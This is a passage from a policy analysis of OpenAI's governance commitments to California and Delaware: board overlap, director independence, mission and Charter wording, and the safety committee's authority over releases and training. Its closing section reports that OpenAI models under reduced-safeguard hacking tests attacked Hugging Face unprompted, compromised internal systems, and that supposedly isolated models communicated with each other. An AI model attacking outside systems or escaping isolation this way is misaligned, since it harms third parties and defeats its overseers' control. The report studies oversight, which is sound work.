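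The stricter reading fits the words better, since "current" adds nothing on the looser one. But the term's apparent purpose favors OpenAI. Christiano has never sat on the PBC's board, so he is probably more independent of it than a director who had just spent a year there. The overlap would also have been about the same if one of the ten earlier directors had left the PBC's board instead, with eight of ten sitting on both boards, compared with nine of eleven now.

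Delaware's condition does not have this problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that it requires the Foundation's board to include, within a year, at least two members who do not serve on the PBC's board. The chair of the safety committee counts toward the two, so Kolter and Christiano are enough. OpenAI has therefore met Delaware's condition and has a good but not certain case that it has met California's. The Foundation said that Christiano's appointment "builds on" its commitments to the attorneys general, but that wording does not claim that the appointment fulfills paragraph 14.

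The requirement in paragraph 14 is small. It doesn't limit how many directors may sit on both boards, so the Foundation could add more, as it did in July. It also sets no deadline for replacing a Foundation-only director who leaves.

Christiano's independence is also in dispute. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. In the version he posted to the forum LessWrong, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he estimated that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

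Some commenters there doubted that Christiano would criticize the company publicly if necessary. One pointed out that he had presumably signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2021 and had never mentioned it. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and had not discussed it publicly, and said he holds no OpenAI equity. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced AI models. The Foundation says he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in that role. None of this gives him a financial reason to favor the PBC, the conflict that the memorandum's terms on directors mainly address.

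### Who decides whether a director is independent?

Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or manager, and must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's own board decides whether a director has such a relationship or interest.

Altman is the only manager on the PBC board, so the other eight directors meet the requirement on employment. Their outside ties are harder to assess. At least five of the nine directors must be independent, and Not For Private Gain lists ties for all of them except Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman. The PBC therefore complies only if its board has judged at least two of Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince to be independent, and those five make up a majority of that board.

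Some of these ties matter more than others. BNY, a large bank, buys OpenAI's products, which gives Vince little reason to put the PBC's profits ahead of the mission, since BNY would benefit from lower prices. Taylor's position is more difficult because Sierra builds its products on OpenAI's models, so it has an interest in when OpenAI releases them and on what terms. D'Angelo has a similar interest through Poe.

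Not For Private Gain rates the PBC "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 15, but accepts that it passes under a narrow definition of independence. The rating is a little harsh because the paragraph leaves the judgment to the board, so the ties alone do not show a breach. A state would probably have to show that the board never made the judgment or made it in bad faith. The better criticism is that nobody outside can check the board's judgment. Before the 2026 appointments, OpenAI's website described every Foundation director except Altman as independent, but did not give the standard it used.

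Stock exchanges also let a company's board judge whether a director is independent, but they add fixed tests, including limits on payments between the company and a director's employer. The PBC might not have to meet those tests even after an IPO, because the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq exempt a company from their majority-independence rule if one holder has more than half of the votes to elect directors, and the Foundation has all of them. Paragraph 15 could then be the only rule that requires an independent majority.

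A director can be independent under paragraph 15 and still sit on both boards, because the paragraph concerns freedom from management and from compromising interests. Taylor, for example, is independent and chairs both. The paragraph applies only to the PBC, and the memorandum sets no independence requirement for the Foundation's board as a whole.

Paragraph 16 requires the PBC to have three committees made up only of independent directors: audit and risk, compensation, and nominations and governance. By September 2026, OpenAI had neither publicly confirmed that the committees existed nor named their members. If the PBC's board excluded everyone with a listed tie, Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would have to staff all three committees.

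### The critics and the Report Card

Before the deal closed, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition argued that too much overlap between the boards makes it hard to tell whose interests the directors serve, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Coalition Challenges OpenAI's Nonprofit Governance*. On the day of the closing, CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* reported related comments from three people. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a coalition member, saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in letting the same people serve on both boards. Steven Adler, who formerly led a product safety team at OpenAI, said the safety committee needed more independence. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", but said that much depended on who sat on it and how far the boards overlapped.

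OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked for details of the safeguards for the Foundation's independence. The Foundation gave the fullest public answer when Christiano was appointed, saying its governance was stronger "with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen went further than the others, calling the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. That was too strong even then, since the nonprofit's board had fired Altman in 2023, although it could not make the decision last. In May 2026 Kolter testified that the safety committee had twice formally requested delays to models. Weissman's doubt is more persuasive about commercial decisions, because there is no public example of the Foundation overruling the PBC on one.

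In October 2026, the website *OpenAI Report Card* graded OpenAI's first year under the memorandum. Its publisher is almost certainly EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that has long opposed the deal. The Report Card quotes a sentence about insufficient safeguards from "our" May 2026 letter to Bonta, and an Economic Security Project press release attributes that letter, with nearly the same sentence, to the coalition. In the letter, the coalition cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives as a reason to ask whether Microsoft had hand-picked the board. The messages may show that Microsoft had influence, but the memorandum gives it no right to appoint anyone.

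The Report Card graded governance "Met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". It is right that only two of the eleven directors sit outside the PBC's board. Its reading of paragraph 14 is more generous to OpenAI than the text is, because it treats the term as a duty to add a Foundation-only director and does not discuss the word "current". Its claim about intent is weaker, because the attorneys general agreed to a term under which most directors were expected to serve on both boards. The coalition's complaint therefore applies at least as much to the states as to OpenAI.

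The Report Card also alleges "a pattern of self-dealing", citing evidence from Musk's lawsuit. These are its main examples:

- OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, while Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held personal stakes in Cerebras.
- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, which has been in talks to sell power to OpenAI.
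- Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion in total.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which is an OpenAI partner.

Other sources support parts of this. India TV's *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* (2026) also puts the Cerebras deal at $20 billion, and Not For Private Gain separately lists Altman's investment in Helion and Taylor's role at Sierra. The claims about stakes in Cerebras and the value of Altman's holdings rest on the court evidence that the Report Card cites. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that EyesOnOpenAI has asked Bonta to investigate the Cerebras contract.

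These facts would establish conflicts of interest, but "self-dealing" implies that the directors used their positions to benefit themselves. For the Cerebras contract, that depends on whether Altman and D'Angelo took part in the decision and whether OpenAI paid a fair price. The Report Card doesn't address either question.

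## What do the terms fix about the mission, and what can still change?

The terms require the PBC to have the same mission as the Foundation and record that mission as it stood when the recapitalization closed. They do not forbid either organization from changing its mission later. Changing the PBC's mission would require an amendment to its certificate of incorporation, the Foundation's written approval and advance notice to both attorneys general. The terms also commit the PBC to the OpenAI Charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but the company has given little sign of how it now regards that promise.

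### The wording of the mission

The Foundation's certificate states its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The PBC's certificate states the same mission in Article III, headed "Public Benefit". The Delaware Department of Justice says the Foundation's mission also includes "the safe development and distribution of such technology". The department had reviewed the transaction for more than a year, so this addition probably reflects something in the Foundation's certificate.

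The mission describes an outcome that OpenAI can achieve without building AGI itself. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that under the certificate, any wish to build AGI must come second to the charitable purpose. It quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI sometimes presents its mission as building AGI, citing the company's job advertisement for a national security account director. A company with that mission can fulfill it by building AGI first, while one whose mission is that AGI goes well might have to slow down or let someone else build it first.

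### Did OpenAI remove "safely" from its mission?

In February 2026, Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, reported in an essay for The Conversation that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. He found the change in OpenAI's Form 990 for 2024, which became public in November 2025. Most US charities file this return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year to show that they still qualify for tax exemption. It includes a short mission description written by the charity itself.

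The mission statement changed across the filings. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reprints the statement from each form, and the table summarizes them.

| Tax years | Stated aim | Words about safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | Advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity | Help the world build "safe AI technology" | Yes |
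| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | Develop and deploy "safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | "Safely", and also "safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None | No |

The 2024 form was the first not to mention safety. Gioino writes that "safely" appeared in every earlier filing, but her own list has it only for 2022 and 2023, and the forms before those used "safe". The 2024 form also dropped the phrase about financial return, which dated from OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement. Software developer Willison (2026) joked in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, a year-by-year comparison, that the company could now start focusing on financial returns.

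However, the certificate sets the mission, not the tax form, and the 2024 form's single sentence is much closer to the certificate's wording than the older statements were. The OpenAI Charter used the same sentence in 2018, four years before "safely" first appeared in a tax form. For at least two years, therefore, OpenAI's tax form included the word "safely" while its legal mission did not, and OpenAI then replaced the form's version with the legal one. There is no public evidence that the certificate changed. Not For Private Gain, which has strong reason to report such a change, rated OpenAI compliant on this point and found no public update to the mission since the recapitalization.

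Gioino quotes OpenAI as explaining that it rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it mainly by building safe AGI and sharing the benefits. "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal", the company wrote. This reasonably explains how the wording came about by 2018, but not why the tax forms kept the older language until 2023.

Ebrahim thinks the change signals that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. That might be true, but the tax form is weak evidence for it, because someone simply copying the legal mission into the form would probably have made the same edit. He also points out that the memorandum gives no sign that Bonta knew about the deletion. This is not surprising, since the form became public only after Bonta's office had signed, and the memorandum refers to the certificate, not the tax filings.

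His third point is better. He argues that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither mission explicitly mentions it. A mission that names safety would give a state an easier case against directors who neglected it. But the memorandum covers safety separately. PBC directors may consider only the mission on safety issues, and the safety committee can halt a release. California also did not need the mission to sue over the Hugging Face attack. It relied on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times.

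The *OpenAI Report Card* gives OpenAI a failing grade for the tax-form edit, under the label "Removed safety from its mission", and says that OpenAI did this as part of the restructuring. The edit did not remove safety from the mission, and the claimed motive is unproven. A regulator could even use the old forms as evidence that OpenAI long understood its mission to include safety.

### Can the Foundation change its own mission?

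Paragraph 3 of the California Attorney General's memorandum says that the PBC's mission "will be identical to that of the NFP". It also says that the Foundation's mission, as its certificate then stated it, "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization".

The phrase "as of" can mean two things here. Lawyers and accountants normally use it to fix a date, as in a balance sheet as of December 31. On that reading, OpenAI promised only that the deal itself would not alter the mission, and amending it a year later would not break the promise. But "as of" can also mean "from that date on", and the word "remain" fits this second meaning. Delaware wrote in its public summary that the Foundation's current mission "will remain in place after the recapitalization", which is closer to the second meaning.

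The first reading is more likely. When the memorandum's drafters wanted a duty to last, they usually said so. For example, the Foundation keeps control "so long as" it holds Class N stock, and the safety committee "has and will continue to have" its authority. The term on the Foundation's mission has no such wording. Not For Private Gain also describes the term as meaning that the recapitalization leaves the mission unchanged. Delaware's "after" has no end date either, and could mean only that the mission survives the closing.

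Paragraph 3 probably does little to stop the Foundation from rewriting its mission later. The Foundation has no shareholders, so its own directors would presumably make the change. The memorandum does not require them to give California advance notice, because its list of events that need 21 days' notice includes changes to the PBC's mission but not the Foundation's.

Other rules restrain the directors more. Under paragraph 5 they must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission", so a director who voted to replace the mission would have to explain how that furthered it. It would be easy to defend a clarification, such as a definition of AGI, but not a switch to general philanthropy. Such a switch is not far-fetched, because Not For Private Gain thought it unclear whether the nonprofit would have kept its mission under the December 2024 plan. The directors also could not free the Foundation's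 assets for a different purpose just by editing the certificate, because the clauses that California cited in 2024 dedicate those assets to the existing purpose. The attorneys general could sue if the directors tried.

### Changing the PBC's mission

The PBC's mission has more protection. Suppose its managers wanted Article III to say that the company's purpose is to develop useful AI products. As long as the Foundation holds its Class N stock, OpenAI would have to go through these steps:

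1. The PBC's board proposes an amendment to Article III, and the shareholders vote on it, as Delaware law ordinarily requires for a change to a certificate.
2. The Foundation gives both attorneys general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents.
3. The Foundation's board approves the amendment in writing.
4. The PBC files the amendment with the state of Delaware, which makes it public.

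None of the steps gives an attorney general a veto. The notice gives the states three weeks to object, negotiate or ask a court to intervene. It goes to the two offices, not the public, so outsiders might not learn of the change until the filing.

The overlap between the boards makes the Foundation's approval a weaker check here too, since most of its directors would already have voted on the amendment at the PBC. But as Foundation directors they have to further the mission, so they could not approve new wording just because investors liked it. If a state challenged the approval, it could ask each director why the change served humanity.

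It is less clear whether a change that followed every step would still breach paragraph 3. The words "will be identical" have no date attached, so they can naturally be read to require that the PBC's mission always match the Foundation's. On that reading, changing the PBC's mission alone would be a breach even after proper notice. But the memorandum also requires notice of a change to the PBC's mission, which would be odd if the parties thought they had ruled one out. The two paragraphs are consistent if the notice requirement covers cases where both organizations change their missions together, or where California agrees to the change.

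The Foundation could amend its own certificate first, without notice, and then tell the states that the PBC had to follow because the memorandum requires identical missions. The states would still get their 21 days' notice before the PBC's amendment, but the Foundation's would already be in force.

A second gap concerns the mission-only rule for safety decisions, which is also in Article III. The notice requirement covers only the mission "as set out" in the certificate, so an amendment that weakened the safety rule without changing the mission would need the Foundation's approval but might not require notice. Such an amendment would conflict with paragraph 8, which says the certificate contains the rule, but California might have to discover the conflict itself.

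Because the PBC had not amended its certificate by September 2026, nobody had yet tested any of these steps.

### The Charter and its promise to stop competing

The OpenAI Charter is a one-page statement that Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. It restates the mission and sets out four principles: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation with other institutions. Its best-known commitment, which Not For Private Gain calls the stop-and-assist commitment, is under long-term safety. OpenAI wrote that it was worried about the last stage of AGI development becoming a race that left no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

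The two states worded the Charter term differently. Under California's paragraph 4, the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". This directly requires only publication, because the rest of the sentence describes the document. According to Delaware's summary, the PBC's mission will include "using the principles" in the Charter, which is a commitment about conduct. A PBC that published the Charter and ignored it would satisfy a literal reading of California's text but not Delaware's. California could reply that "will use" is also a promise. It would have some support from Delaware's side, since a lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got".

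California's text also identifies the Charter as the document published on OpenAI's website, without a date. OpenAI could argue that an edited version of the page is the Charter. The state would answer that the parties meant the version published in October 2025. Either way, changing the Charter requires neither notice nor the Foundation's approval, so OpenAI could revise its principles far more easily than its mission.

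Not For Private Gain welcomed the Charter term but said that it does not legally bind the PBC because the commitment is not in the PBC's certificate. Principles on a website cannot define what directors must put first, as the certificate can. If the PBC's directors decided to keep racing a rival that met the Charter's description, they would break no duty that the certificate imposes on them. They would have to balance the public benefit against the interests of shareholders, who would lose a great deal of money if OpenAI stopped competing. Before the recapitalization, investors had signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their returns.

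The group is right about the directors' duties, but that doesn't mean the promise has no legal force. OpenAI made the Charter commitment to two states, and Not For Private Gain itself says that OpenAI risks legal action if it disregards such commitments. The mission-only rule could also help, because whether to stop a race that leaves no time for precautions is arguably a safety issue. If so, the directors could not consider the shareholders' losses. They could still conclude that continuing served the mission better, for example because they trusted their own safety work more than the rival's.

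Even a willing board would find the promise hard to apply. Suppose OpenAI's directors came to believe that Anthropic, a rival AI company, was likely to build AGI within two years. The Charter says "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" might typically be enough to trigger the promise. But the directors would also have to decide whether Anthropic would get there before OpenAI and whether it was value-aligned and safety-conscious, terms the Charter does not define. No outsider has a say in these decisions. The Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", and an agreement by one competitor to withdraw in favor of another could raise antitrust problems.

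These questions are less remote than they were in 2018. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in an August 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, OpenAI reaches AGI first and the promise never applies. But if AGI is that close, a rival slightly ahead of OpenAI would easily pass the two-year test.

### What OpenAI has said about the promise since

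OpenAI does not appear to have revised the Charter. The promise is in both the version that Not For Private Gain checked in September and a copy from June 2026. Parts of the text are dated, including a reference to the strategy OpenAI had refined "over the past two years" and a statement that the company publishes most of its research.

On April 26, 2026, however, OpenAI issued a second set of principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the mission and lists five principles to guide the company's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The post does not mention the Charter or the promise to stop competing. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further. That could mean a joint pause, but it does not commit OpenAI to give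 up its own project and help someone else's.

The Charter stayed online with its promise to step aside for a safer competitor, and nothing in Altman's post withdraws that promise, although Euronews (2026) took the post to mean that OpenAI would no longer keep it. But the new list does seem to have taken over the Charter's role in practice. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its work "is guided by five core principles" and linked to the post. Under Delaware's condition, the PBC is supposed to be using the Charter's principles.

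The two lists are compatible, and both call for spreading benefits widely and preventing a few from gaining too much power. But if OpenAI means the new list to replace the old one, it has not kept the pledge in Altman's post to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". Not For Private Gain has asked the PBC to say in its first annual report whether it still stands by the promise and how it has prepared to keep it.

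On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed a different answer to the danger of a race. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for common standards that would require every developer to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. OpenAI writes that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other labs were following comparable standards. Shared thresholds would address that problem better than the Charter does, because they would slow all competitors at once. But OpenAI also writes that AI developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally", and that it wants many companies to succeed. The statement does not mention the Charter's promise, which applies when OpenAI should stop competing.

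## Who decides on safety and security?

The PBC's managers and directors make the first decisions on safety and security, and on these issues the directors may consider only the mission. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule them, and it can halt a model's release even if the model meets all of OpenAI's own standards. But OpenAI has not published the two documents that define the committee's powers, and it is unclear how much control the committee has over training and testing before a release.

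### The mission-only rule

Paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's memorandum requires the PBC's certificate to contain the mission-only rule. Under this rule, the board "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". The Delaware statement has almost identical wording.

The ordinary duty to balance the mission, shareholders' returns and the interests of others affected would give the directors much more freedom than paragraph 8 does, because the law doesn't set weights for the three. The law also protects directors whose decision was informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Under this default rule, directors may put safety first but almost never have to, a choice that paragraph 8 removes.

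The operating agreement of OpenAI's old for-profit company changed the default for all decisions, as Not For Private Gain noted in its May 2025 letter, but the PBC's certificate changes it only for safety and security.

The legal basis is section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which gives the board the power to manage a corporation unless the statute or the company's certificate provides otherwise. Companies mostly use this exception to give some of the board's powers to someone else, such as a large shareholder. OpenAI's certificate instead leaves the power with the PBC's directors and limits the reasons they may act on.

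A shareholder unhappy with an expensive safety decision might argue that the rule goes too far because, under the law on public benefit corporations, directors "shall" balance the three interests. OpenAI would have a good answer, since the exception in section 141(a) is broad and the certificate has contained the rule since the PBC's first day, so no shareholder could claim to be surprised by it. The shareholder would also gain little by winning, because directors who delay a product for safety reasons would normally satisfy the ordinary balancing duty too. The rule matters most when directors want to put money first, and shareholders are unlikely to complain in that case.

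### One release decision under both rules

Suppose the PBC's managers want to release a new model in October. The model is good at finding security flaws in software, and its safeguards block most but not all attempts to misuse it. OpenAI's engineers want three more months to strengthen the safeguards. Waiting would cost $3 billion in sales and let a rival launch first.

Under the ordinary rule, the directors could release the model in October. They would have to consider the people hackers might harm, but they could decide that $3 billion and a lead over a rival mattered more. They could also wait. A court would probably accept either choice if the directors had studied the risk and had no personal stake.

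Under paragraph 8, the directors must ask which date makes it more likely that AGI benefits all of humanity. This requirement changes which factors they can consider.

| Consideration | Ordinary balancing | Mission-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders lose $3 billion in sales | Counts | Does not count |
| Hackers use the model to harm people | Counts | Counts, because the mission covers all of humanity |
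| A rival takes OpenAI's customers | Counts | Counts only if it makes a good outcome from AGI less likely |
| OpenAI has less money for safety research | Counts | Probably counts |
| The Foundation's shares lose value, leaving it less to give away | Counts | Probably does not count, because the Foundation is a stockholder too |

The rule stops directors from treating money as a goal in itself, but it leaves room for them to consider the money OpenAI needs for its own work, and this is its weakest point. A director could argue in good faith that OpenAI can make AGI safe only if it stays near the front of the field, and that it can afford to stay there only by selling products. OpenAI gave a similar reason for creating a for-profit in 2019.

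The two rules would still lead to different decisions in some cases. If the managers wanted an October launch because a strong quarter would raise the price of the planned share offering, the directors would have no mission-based reason to refuse the engineers their three months. Under the ordinary rule, the directors could have approved the October launch.

The same release can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on why the directors approved it. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general in 2025 to require written records, made at the time, showing that the Safety and Security Committee considered only the mission in major decisions such as releases. This seems one of its most useful suggestions, because without such records a state would have to reconstruct the directors' motives from emails and testimony after something had gone wrong.

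The group also worries that the Foundation's warrant could bias the committee towards speed, because it gives the Foundation more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The effect is probably small. The price would have to grow by about 17% a year to reach the target, and a delay of a few months would rarely determine whether it did. The Foundation's ordinary stake already gives it a similar interest in the PBC's growth.

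### The committee and its contract

Paragraph 9 keeps the Safety and Security Committee at the Foundation, so its members act as Foundation directors and owe their duty to the mission. Its members at closing were Kolter (the chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Christiano joined in September 2026. All except Kolter and Christiano are also directors of the PBC.

This overlap explains why, under paragraph 8, the mission-only rule in the PBC's certificate also covers what the committee's members do "in their capacities as such", although as Foundation directors they already have to put the mission first. If Seligman, for example, votes on the committee to hold back a profitable product, a shareholder might accuse her of neglecting her duty as a PBC director. The rule protects her against that claim.

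The committee's power over the PBC comes from a contract. Under the old structure, the committee could instruct the business. But the PBC has its own board, and another corporation's committee has no authority over it unless the PBC agrees. Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed a corporation to promise a shareholder that it will get someone's approval before acting. Under paragraph 9, the PBC and the Foundation had to sign an agreement giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization".

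Those phrases could mean that the PBC can't release a model until the committee approves it. But "effective" could also describe a weaker arrangement, in which the PBC can release a model unless the committee objects. The reference to earlier practice doesn't settle the question for outsiders, who don't know what that practice was. The best clue is Kolter's May 2026 testimony about requests the committee made "prior to final review", which suggests that it reviews at least some models before release.

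The Foundation and the PBC can amend the contract, and most of the people who would approve the change sit on both boards. OpenAI must send California any material amendment "promptly", which could mean afterwards. Paragraph 11 does require advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, which would surely include an amendment that weakened the approval right. But it sets no minimum notice period, whereas OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of a change to the PBC's mission.

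The contract has an advantage over the Foundation's other powers because paragraphs 9 and 11 do not depend on Class N stock. As worded, they would let the committee keep its powers even if the Foundation gave up that stock. The mission-only rule would be less secure. It would still be one of OpenAI's commitments to the states, but the PBC would no longer need the Foundation's approval to remove it from the certificate. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will also survive an IPO.

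### Halting a release

Paragraph 11 gives the committee authority to require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting the release of a model or AI system. It can do this even when "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

The thresholds are mainly those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. The framework sorts models by dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and requires stronger safeguards as a model crosses each threshold. If the committee had to follow the thresholds, it could only check whether the PBC had obeyed its own rules. Paragraph 11 lets the committee stop the October release in the example above even if the model meets every requirement in the framework.

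This independence from the framework mattered in 2026. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for the release. But as Not For Private Gain pointed out that month, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year, and the framework contained no safeguards for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework, but until it did, the committee had to judge Astra without an established standard. Only the committee's general authority under paragraph 11 clearly allowed it to insist on more than the company proposed.

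### The chair

Paragraph 10 requires the committee's chair to be a Foundation director who does not sit on the PBC's board. The chair may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer, and receives all the information that the PBC's directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about AI and AGI safety and security. The memorandum names Kolter as chair at the time of the closing.

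The chair's access to information depends on what reaches the PBC's board. If OpenAI's staff notice a problem and never tell the directors, paragraph 10 gives the chair no right to hear about it. The committee may have wider rights under its unpublished documents, and it could presumably question the staff, but it would have to know what to ask.

The chair's position is also insecure. The Foundation's board presumably appoints the committee, and a majority of the board could replace Kolter with any other Foundation-only director, currently either Christiano or someone new. Paragraph 10 sets no qualifications for the chair. OpenAI might not have to tell California before the change, since the new chair would have the same authority as the old one.

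### What counts as "safety and security"?

The memorandum does not define "safety and security", although the phrase determines the reach of both the mission-only rule and the committee's approval right. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly described how it interprets the phrase. Releasing a model that can carry out cyberattacks is clearly a safety decision, and changing the price of a subscription is clearly not. Much of what the PBC does is harder to classify:

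- It signs a contract with the Pentagon. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed the one that OpenAI has.
- It decides how much computing power its safety researchers get.
- It lobbies against a bill that would require safety tests.
- It changes ChatGPT in a way that makes people use it more but also makes some vulnerable users depend on it.

Presumably the PBC's directors are the first to judge whether a decision concerns safety and security. They have some reason to define those terms narrowly, because they can weigh shareholders' interests on any question they treat as commercial.

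The committee may be able to prevent this. Paragraph 8 counts "all actions and decisions" of the committee's members as safety and security issues, and extends the rule to the PBC board's decisions "with respect to such matters". If the committee took up the Pentagon contract, the PBC's directors would arguably have to consider only the mission when voting on it. OpenAI could reply that the committee can act only within its own authority, and the extent of that authority depends on documents the public cannot read.

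One of these documents is a unanimous written consent dated September 15, 2024, in which the nonprofit's directors set out the committee's authority. (Directors can make a decision without a meeting by all signing such a consent.) The memorandum quotes only one passage from it, on overseeing and reviewing safety and security "processes and practices" in "model development and deployment". The other document is the contract that contains the approval right. California is entitled to a copy, so at least one regulator can check it. But Not For Private Gain found no public information about the contract in September, including whether it was still in place, and has asked OpenAI to publish both documents.

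OpenAI may have good reasons to keep some of this private, for example if the documents describe how it protects its models from theft. That would not justify withholding a definition of "safety and security", which would do little to help anyone steal the models.

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "partially compliant" with paragraph 12, the promise on risks to teens and others, because the company has added protections for minors but faces lawsuits claiming they are inadequate.

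### Do the powers reach training and internal use?

OpenAI trains a model, tests it, and usually lets its employees use it before any customer does. The committee can clearly oversee these earlier stages, because its authority covers "model development" as well as deployment. Whether it can stop them is less certain, since paragraph 11 mentions only halting a release.

OpenAI could argue that "up to and including halting the release" makes a halted release the most drastic measure the committee may require. Stopping a large training run can be more expensive than delaying a product, so on this view the committee could not require it. The committee could answer that pausing training is an ordinary way to reduce a risk, and that its approval right in paragraph 9 also covers the PBC's safety decisions during development. The committee's reading seems better, because it would make little sense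 to give it an approval right over safety in development but no power to stop a dangerous training run.

The position on internal use is similar. "Release" normally means giving a model to people outside the company, but "deployment" can also include use by employees. OpenAI uses the word this way in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which says that a model goes through research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Preparedness Framework also applies to internal models. However, Not For Private Gain notes that the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules, applies largely to externally deployed models.

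The November post has the clearest public description of the committee's part in these stages. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and the determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and "overseen" by the committee. This wording leaves open whether the committee sees every decision or only some, so a model could perhaps go from research to use by thousands of employees without the committee's approval.

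Some of the most serious risks could appear before a release. When Christiano explained why he joined the committee, he wrote that he was most worried about AI systems taking over AI research, which could lead to very rapid progress within a few months. An AI developer could reach that point with a model it had never released. If the committee could act only on releases, it would have no formal say over the risk that most worries its newest member. Christiano also listed "slowing development as necessary" among the steps that developers can take, so he evidently doesn't regard safety as only a question of when to launch.

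OpenAI's own proposals could give the committee a more definite role. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well.) Ideally, this documentation would be a "safety case", a detailed argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. The committee could approve or reject such a document before a training run went ahead.

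### How often has the committee used its powers?

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had "sort of formally requested" two delays. He said its questions and requests for more data before a final review had also delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

Kolter was under oath and in a position to know, so there is little reason to doubt the basic facts, which refute the claim that the committee approves everything. But he did not identify the models, and the delays may have happened before the recapitalization, when the nonprofit still controlled the business directly. He also said "requested", while paragraph 11 refers to authority to "require". A request that the company accepts has the same result, but it does not show what would happen if the company refused.

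The lack of pushback may mean that the PBC's managers accept that the committee has the final word, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything expensive enough to provoke an argument. If the managers accepted a one-week delay for more test results, that would be much weaker evidence of the committee's authority than if they accepted a three-month delay while a rival took the market. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI compliant on this term but notes that there are few details about when and why the committee acted.

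### The Hugging Face incident

The July attack on Hugging Face began during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models ran with reduced safeguards so that the tests could measure the full risk. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

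Not For Private Gain's September review lists several points at which OpenAI might have prevented the attack. In May, a team noticed that models that were supposed to be isolated were communicating with each other, but the company did not understand the significance. On June 27, staff connected suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI fixed it and resumed the tests on July 7. The company learned that its models were responsible for the attack only after Hugging Face made it public.

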